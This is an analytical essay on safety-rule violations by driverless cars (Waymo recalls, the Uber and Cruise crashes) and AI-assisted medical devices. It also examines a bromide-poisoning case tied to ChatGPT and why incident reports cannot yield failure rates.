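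RSS has a built-in limit of this kind. It is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one, since on a busy highway other cars can always hit it. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle that follows the RSS principles is not legally responsible for an accident. This may be a fair way to divide blame, but it does little for an injured pedestrian, and it makes the choice of parameters a choice about liability too.

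The Waymo car in Santa Monica could have hit the girl whatever following distance it kept, because she was not a vehicle in its lane. The relevant RSS rule covers limited visibility, and to apply it an engineer has to decide how fast a hidden child might emerge. IEEE's overview cites studies with maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4 m/s for jogging, and one figure of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. If a child is 2 metres from the path of a car going 17 mph, the car travels about 8 metres before the child reaches its path at the walking speed, but less than 4 metres at the jogging speed.

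The engineer also has to decide whether to assume that a child is there. Koopman and colleagues discussed almost the same scene six years before the crash. They wrote that a car that assumed every parked vehicle was hiding a child would cause permanent gridlock, and that one that ignored the possibility would be reckless. They proposed that the car adjust its caution to the evidence, being less cautious in the middle of the night, more cautious when children are nearby, and slowing almost to a stop when a ball rolls into the road. They left the mathematics to future work. For each level of caution, an engineer can prove that the car will stop in time, but choosing the level still requires a judgement about how likely a child is to be there.

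## Case reports from driving

A proof that a car will stop in time assumes that its software detects what matters and responds as the rule requires. Reports of individual violations show how those assumptions fail on real roads. In the United States, some of the most detailed accounts come from manufacturers, who must send NHTSA a Part 573 report for every safety recall, describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo filed five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026, over how its cars handled school buses, closed freeway lanes (twice), a flooded road and a police officer directing traffic. A company has reasons to describe its own failures mildly, so it helps to compare its account with records from school districts, state officials and accident investigators.

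To stay stopped for a school bus, the software has to identify the bus, keep track of it, and put the duty to stay stopped ahead of its other goals. Violations can be sorted by where this process broke down:

- *Not perceived*: the software never identified the thing it should have responded to, such as a sign closing a freeway ramp.
- *Outranked*: it identified the thing but gave priority to another goal.
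- *Answered too weakly*: it responded in the right way but not enough, for example by slowing down when it should have stopped.
- *Forgotten*: it identified the thing, lost track of it, and then acted as if it were no longer there.

The remedy depends on the type of failure. A better camera model can help a car that misses a closure sign, but not one that identifies a school bus and drives past it anyway.

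### The school bus

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that a Waymo car with no safety operator inside approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. The car then swung right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and turned left again to drive the full length of the bus's left side. It passed close to the children and to the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

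Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, which requires the software to predict other road users' intentions. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software made these predictions. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

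In these cases the car had identified the bus but put a lesser goal ahead of staying stopped. According to Waymo, the feature that keeps its cars out of the way predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. A change to one component had made an existing one work incorrectly. Such effects are a good reason to repeat road tests after a software change, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said a company would have to. A runtime monitor with a fixed rule could have skipped the prediction and checked only whether the bus's lights were flashing and the car was moving, though it would still have relied on the cameras to detect the lights.

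Waymo also dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found this event through its own monitoring, and no traffic ticket followed. It may not be the Atlanta event, since NHTSA describes that car as stopping first. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix (an unscheduled update), which the cars received in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

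Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo said all of them had the defect because they ran the affected software. Unlike a mechanical defect, which may affect only some of the cars in a recall, a software defect can reach a whole fleet within weeks. A software fix can spread just as fast, and Waymo had already updated every car by the time it filed the recall.

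By then, officials in Austin, Texas, doubted that the fix had worked. The city's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it and was still in the road. The Robot Report noted that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, according to the district, and that the company received its 20th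 citation of the school year by 1 December.

Waymo's filing includes only 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least eight of the district's 20 are missing. The district counted every citation since the school year began, while Waymo counted only those it traced to the August release. The last citation in Waymo's count came three days before the hotfix reached the whole fleet. Waymo submitted the form on 10 December but did not mention any passings after the fix, so someone who read only the form would think the problem was over.

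Reports from Atlanta also suggest that the August release was not the only cause. The city's schools counted six passings "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it came three months before the release. Waymo's account is consistent with this, because its engineers were investigating increased rates of passing, which implies that some cars were passing buses before the increase.

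On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The hotfix may still have done what it was designed to do, because a recall can remove one cause of a violation while others remain. In Austin on 12 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and moved off only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The August release may have had nothing to do with that violation.

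Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could all have happened between November 2025 and March 2026. It is also evidence of improvement, since Austin alone issued 20 citations in the autumn of 2025 and the months since March 2026 include parts of two school terms. However, a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and act on it, and the January passing is on the public record largely because the bus had exterior cameras.

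Waymo argues in the filing that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were working normally when the cars drove past the buses, and that no collisions occurred. Those sensors would help with a child in plain view, but a bus can hide a child who is about to step out from in front of it, just as the Chevrolet Suburban hid the girl in Santa Monica. Requiring every driver to wait protects that child without relying on anyone to see them in time.

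### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo launched freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. The first 13 entries led to the June 2026 recall, and the other 11 led to a second recall in November.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
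| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and recalled 3,871 systems |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the cars' operating conditions |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway service and recalled the fleet |

The cars in the first two rows did not all fail in the same way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them and entered planned construction zones. The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says their software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a case of outranking and the second a failure of perception, as in Phoenix. Waymo does not state how many of the seven cars each explanation applies to.

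Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling home to San Francisco in May when their Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone. He told CBS San Francisco that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car and that Waymo gave Slade three free rides. His account doesn't show why the car sped up, but it fits the filing, in which Waymo admits that its cars might drive through these zones "at speed".

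A particular software release introduced the school bus defect. Waymo did not attribute the freeway defect to any release, and the production dates on the form go back to March 2022. The June remedy addressed both suspected causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo added better information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June.

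Waymo cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Citing the new recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November in which cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. Three days earlier, Waymo had changed its approved operating conditions to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

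On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", saying they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two recent incidents the department cited. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break by slowing all the lanes behind them. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

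The dates of these incidents are not entirely clear. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, puts a construction-zone entry on 5 November and the attempt to pass the police on 6 November. The three cars near Burlingame could have entered on 5 November or could be the three that Waymo reported for 9 November. The uncertainty does not affect the department's main complaint, which was that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

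The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. The company has also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests there with trained staff behind the wheel. It filed the second freeway recall on 19 November without a finished remedy. According to Rivers, the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

The entries on 9 November show why narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) can fail as a remedy. A company can use a map and a schedule to keep its cars away from construction that a highway agency has announced, but the map may not show cones that a crew put out an hour ago, and a police traffic break moves along the road. To stay out of those closures, the car has to recognise them when it gets there, which it had been failing to do. Excluding every freeway avoids the problem, because the map reliably shows where the freeways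 are, but it also removes the service Waymo wanted to provide.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road with a 40-mph limit in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but only slowed down. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

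Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards. If a shape ahead may be a pothole or only a shadow, a lower speed reduces the damage if it is a pothole and causes little delay if it is a shadow. But a car that enters deep water slowly can still float or stall, so when it can't determine whether the road is passable, the safe choice is to stop or turn back. Waymo doesn't explain why its software didn't do this, and left the form's field for the cause blank. One guess is that the software was balancing the danger of the water against the danger of a collision from behind, since the defect concerns only "higher speed roadways", where stopping in a lane risks such a collision.

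The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) credits federal regulators with identifying the flaw. But Waymo records on the recall form that it restricted its cars on the day of the incident and that its own Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions were an interim remedy that kept the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reminded Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy.

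The interim limits may not have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have had lower speed limits and so fallen outside the recall, but the pattern resembles the one on the freeways. Forecasts can predict which part of a city is likely to flood, but a car still has to assess the water in front of it.

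### A police officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of Waymo's filing by the car news site AutoSpies. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car followed the officer's directions, that something temporarily obstructed the officer, and that a collision followed.

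The car's software detected the instruction but did not retain it. An order to stop applies until the officer cancels it, whether or not the driver can still see the officer. Temporal logic can express this rule with the *until* operator, which here requires the car to stay stopped until an officer waves it on. To follow the rule, software must store the instruction and keep applying it through gaps in its view, rather than decide only from what its cameras show at each moment. The same applies to a school bus when a lorry passes between the bus and the waiting car.

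Waymo began sending an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash. It filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as the second freeway recall. A car that stores an officer's instructions also needs a way to discard them, because the officer may leave the intersection without waving it on, and a car that waited forever would block the road.

### Tempe and San Francisco

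Two earlier cases involved companies that have since stopped developing driverless taxis. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 30 metres.

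The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian among vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Nothing had blocked the car's view, unlike in the police officer case, where the software also failed to use what it had detected earlier. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

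The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point because the company was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and cited Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

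In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic. The woman's legs were visible in one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

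This was mainly a failure of perception, and the fallback made it worse. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but not when a person is under the car. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video, expecting it to make the dragging clear without explanation, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Companies' reports about their own crashes may omit the most important facts.

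### Why case reports do not give a rate

A detailed case report can establish how a violation happened. An engineer reading Waymo's account of the school bus defect would know which release to examine, which component had changed and what the software miscalculated. The engineer could then replay a recorded encounter on both the old and new versions to see whether the fix works in that situation. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a claim that a car always stays stopped for school buses.

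Calculating a violation rate requires a count of the occasions on which a violation could have happened. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The 20 citations in Austin would amount to one failure in 100 if the cars had met 2,000 stopped buses, but one in 10,000 if they had met 200,000. The citations also do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

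The reports also miss an unknown number of violations. The event that Waymo dates to 22 September 2025 led to no citation, and outsiders know of it only because Waymo's own monitoring found it. NHTSA had a single media report when it opened its investigation, but it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely. A city with cameras on its buses will probably report more violations than one without, even if the cars behave the same way in both.

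Counts of violations before and after a fix can also mislead, because the two periods may differ in length. Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 school bus passings, 40 in the two months when the defective software was in wide use and 60 in the roughly nine months of school since the fix. Most would have happened after the fix, yet the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to fewer than 7. NHTSA's finding that a majority of incidents came after the remedy date shows that the violations continued, but not that they continued at the same rate.

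At least 15 of the 24 freeway entries happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so the seven entries on 18 May may be closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones. Treating them as independent would make the estimated rate look more certain than it is. If the first car's entry raised an alarm for the whole fleet, the cars behind it could stay out.

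## Case reports from medicine

When a medical device malfunctions or injures someone in the United States, the public record is often just a short report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives several hundred thousand such reports a year, according to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A hospital must report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. It does not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so many violations that cause no harm never reach the database.

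A report does not establish that the device caused the event. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a reporter can classify an event as a death if the device may have been a factor in it. Reporters can file without anyone having examined the device, and a company that files a report can still deny that its product was at fault. FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often hospitals use each device.

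Tracing an event to machine learning is even harder, because the database has no field for whether a device uses it. Reuters worked around this by matching the reports to an FDA list of 1,357 products that use AI. Its investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports about those products between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Identifying the cause of a problem requires knowing how the particular device works. Some of the 115 reports may concern ordinary bugs such as frozen screens, and some of the others may concern errors by a learned model that the reporter described only as inaccurate output.

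### The TruDi sinus navigator

Sinus surgeons work very close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. A navigation system shows them where the tip of an instrument is on a scan taken before the operation. In TruDi, which the Johnson & Johnson company Acclarent launched in 2018, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip. The computer uses that current to calculate the tip's position and displays it on the scan, which staff have already aligned with the patient's head. A tracker on the forehead corrects for movement. This description comes from a 2023 filing with the FDA, which Innolitics reproduces.

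Acclarent's announcement in PR Newswire (2022) describes two new features that use machine learning. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest route to a target without crossing bone.

TruSeg's alert is in effect a runtime monitor, and it can miss a danger in two ways. The model can make a machine learning error by labeling an artery in the wrong place, and the alert may then stay silent as the instrument approaches the real artery. The alert can also fail without any machine learning error if the magnetic tracking is wrong. It uses the same tracking as the display, so if the tracking is off by 5 mm, the alert will be too. In either case, a surgeon who had come to trust the alert might take its silence as reassurance.

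Before Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury over about three years, according to Tuoi Tre News. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. In most of the injuries, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

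Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

The reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but these counts don't show whether the rate per operation rose, because Reuters gives no figure for how many operations involved TruDi. Surgeons perform over 250,000 sinus operations a year in the United States, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*. Suppose they used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 20,000 a year afterwards. The first three years would have produced 8 reports from 6,000 operations, and the next four would have produced 100 from 80,000, so both rates would be about 1.3 per thousand. If use had stayed constant, the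 rate would have risen about ninefold.

Reporting habits may have changed as well. Acclarent issued two recall notices for TruDi products during the later period, and surgeons learn from such notices what to look for and whom to call. If hospitals had reported one malfunction in 20 before the change and one in five after it, the count would have quadrupled even with no increase in malfunctions. More frequent reporting is a weaker explanation for the rise in injuries, from one to at least 10, because hospitals must report serious injuries. Greater use could still explain that rise.

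Surgeons report similar problems with other navigators. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) examined 1,565 FDA reports on all sinus navigation systems from 2018 to 2022. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems, second only to systems that did not work at all. The reports also included 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. The odds of a leak were about 16 times higher with imprecision than with other device problems, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few leaks (95% confidence interval about 4 to 74). By Reuters' count, TruDi could account for only a small share of these reports.

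The two recalls also suggest causes other than machine learning. In November 2021, within weeks of first publicizing the new features, Acclarent recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that it had calibrated incorrectly. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences. A badly calibrated instrument can appear in the wrong place on the screen even if the software works well. Any count that starts in late 2021 may therefore include the effects of both the new features and the calibration error.

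The second recall, in September 2023, did involve software. When surgeons used a curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of the software, the display showed its tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" but does not state whether the change was related to the learned features. The two could be indirectly related, because engineers who add a learned model to a product also change the ordinary code around it. A mistake in that code can make the display show an instrument in the wrong place even if the model labels every artery correctly. In that case, adding machine learning would have contributed to the error, but retraining the model would not fix it.

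### The two stroke lawsuits

Neither recall names the balloon devices involved in the two lawsuits. In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, used TruDi while inserting a balloon to widen Erin Ralph's sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Doctors later removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain.

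The same surgeon was using TruDi on Donna Fernihough when, according to her lawsuit, a carotid artery "blew". She had a stroke that day, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) gives as 19 May 2023. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026.

Ralph did not at first know whom to blame. She asked a Texas court to let her question Acclarent before she sued, and Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, sets out the three possibilities in her petition:

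- the surgeon was negligent, including in how he used the device
- the doctor responsible for neuromonitoring, which tracks nerve function during surgery, misread the signals or failed to pass them on
- the navigation device was defective, particularly because of its use of AI

Her lawyer told the court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The surgeon's records indicated that he did not know he was near the carotid artery, and the neuromonitoring company's representative had testified that everything seemed to be working. In June 2024 the appeals court refused her request because she had not shown why she needed the testimony before suing. The ruling was procedural and does not help establish the cause.

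The surgeon's records are consistent with a wrong position on the screen, a missing alert or a misreading of a correct display. The same surgeon used the navigator in both operations, so having two cases rather than one does not point to the software as the cause. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees up to 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. A court may consider these payments when it weighs his evidence. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

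Fernihough's suit makes the most specific allegation about machine learning. It claims that the surgeon warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company still rushed the technology to market with a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. Reuters could not verify either claim, and a court order keeps the supporting documents from the public.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it means little unless we know what Acclarent measured. Suppose the model correctly labelled 80% of the points that make up an artery on the scan. The errors might all lie along the artery's edges, within a fraction of a millimetre of the true boundary, or the model might have missed a fifth of the artery's length. Both would score 80%, but missing part of the artery would be far more dangerous.

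The magnetic tracking has a clearer limit of 2 mm, but this too is a kind of average, the root mean square. If nine readings are off by 1 mm and a tenth is off by 5 mm, the root mean square is 1.8 mm and the system meets its specification. A surgeon working beside an artery also needs a limit on the worst error. The FDA cleared the third version of TruDi in July 2023, after both operations. In test results reproduced by Innolitics, that version's average error was 0.55 mm on the bench and 1.2 mm in simulated use, almost the same as the second version's. The manufacturer submitted no clinical data, and the filing's summary includes no figure for how accurately the software labels anatomy.

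Surgeons still have reason to use navigation. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of the field, cites a pooled analysis in which the odds of a major complication were 64% lower when surgeons used image guidance. To find out what machine learning added, researchers would have to compare TruDi operations with the learned features on and off, using records of what the system displayed. On the public evidence, tracking, calibration or display faults explain a wrong instrument position more directly than a labelling error does. A labelling error could still have suppressed an alert that might have prevented an injury.

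### A heart monitor and a fetal scan

Medtronic's implanted LINQ monitors record a patient's heart rhythm and send suspicious episodes to a clinic. They raise many false alerts, so the company added AccuRhythm AI, a learned model that reviews the episodes and removes those it classifies as false. The FDA received at least 16 reports alleging that these monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to Tuoi Tre News. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, and told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

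The one miss that Medtronic accepts may not be a violation. Medtronic's *LINQ II™ ICM ISW* says the model is intended to reduce false alerts and warns that it may suppress a true one. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* reports that in validation the model removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and kept 99% of the true ones. At that rate, it would suppress about one true alert in 100, so a single miss is within the promised performance, as it is for the imaging tool authorised to find nine tumours in ten.

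FDA reports are a poor way to find out whether the true rate of misses is higher than promised. When the model suppresses a true episode, the clinic gets no alert, so staff have little reason to suspect a miss unless the patient has symptoms or another test reveals the problem. Far more than 16 misses could have gone unreported. A miss may also be unrelated to AccuRhythm, because the model reviews only episodes that the implant has flagged.

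One report to the FDA alleges that the learned model in Sonio Detect, software that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, is "faulty" and labels fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report mentions no harm to patients. An article in Tuoi Tre News dates it to June 2025 in the main text but to June 2022 in a pull-quote. Samsung Medison, which owns the software, says that the report does not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA has not asked for any action.

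Mislabelling would clearly be a model error, but one complaint cannot show how common it is. A wrong label is also easier to catch than a suppressed heart alert, because the person doing the scan sees the image and the label on the same screen. The danger would be greater if staff used the labels as a checklist. If the software labelled another structure as the heart, for example, they might think they had already examined the heart and move on.

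### Bromide poisoning and a general chatbot

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports a case involving ChatGPT, a general chatbot rather than a product sold for medical use. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to escape, and doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

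The doctors subtracted the chloride and bicarbonate levels in the patient's blood from the sodium level, which normally leaves a small positive number. His result was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. Bromide can register as chloride on a standard test, so the negative result suggested that much of the measured chloride was really bromide. A dedicated test later found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

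As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well without medication two weeks after he left.

The evidence that bromide made the patient ill is strong, but the evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is much weaker. It is mainly his own account, given while he was recovering from psychosis. Eichenberger and colleagues never obtained the conversation and acknowledge that they cannot know what he read. They suspect that the chatbot had suggested bromide for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted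 to know.

It is unclear which constraint ChatGPT could have violated, because it had no declared medical use. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when asked about the case, OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. These terms resemble an operating condition, such as Waymo keeping its cars off a freeway, but they bind only the user and do not stop ChatGPT from answering a question about diet.

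A constraint on behaviour, such as "never suggest a toxic substance for someone to eat", would be more useful. The doctors' test does not show a violation of that rule, because they say they asked only what could replace chloride, and bromide is a reasonable answer for some chemical purposes. They expected ChatGPT to ask about the purpose first, as a medical professional would. Requiring that might have protected this patient, but it would also mean needless questions for people who were asking about chemistry. Without the patient's conversation, nobody can tell whether he mentioned food, and therefore whether ChatGPT broke even the weaker rule.

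OpenAI has adopted at least one such aim. In 2025 it said that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. The company also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and can hardly claim that this product has no medical purpose, although its terms tell users to verify its information and exercise independent professional judgement about patients.

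### Harder to trace than a car crash

Investigators of a robotaxi incident can usually expect recordings from the car, and sometimes from a school bus or a passer-by. Medical incidents often leave much less evidence. The version of TruDi on the market at the time of the two strokes could not archive patient data, according to the comparison in the 2023 filing. The third version added that function. There may therefore be no lasting record of what the surgeon saw on the screen, and privacy rules and court orders can keep the public from seeing any records that do exist.

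A driverless car carries out its own decisions, but a surgeon using TruDi moves the instrument, and the patient who consulted ChatGPT bought the bromide. The person acting on the system's output can be a good safeguard. In the study of FDA reports on sinus navigation, surgeons were more likely to abandon navigation when it was imprecise than when it had other faults. If the surgeon notices an error, it may be recorded only in a malfunction report, or not at all. If the surgeon misses it, investigators have to work out both what the machine displayed and what a competent person should have concluded from it.

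The harm may also appear long after the error. Ralph's stroke became apparent only after she had left hospital, and the man who took bromide did so for three months before he sought help. A suppressed heart alert might not matter until the patient collapses, or might never matter. By then the software may have changed. Eichenberger and colleagues could not tell whether their patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so they could not have rerun his questions on the right version even if he had remembered them word for word.

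## Rates across car fleets, medical devices and hospitals

Calculating a system's crash or error rate requires a count of the miles driven or patients treated, and judging whether that rate is good requires a comparison, such as human drivers or ordinary care. Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can calculate a driverless crash rate only for a company that discloses its mileage, which in practice means Waymo. For medical devices, the number of uses is usually unknown.

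### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and cover crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the software handed control to a human at the last moment.

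A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For an automated driving system (ADS), the deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies that run these systems must also file monthly reports on lesser crashes, generally those that cause more than $1,000 of damage. They must report crashes below that threshold only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it.

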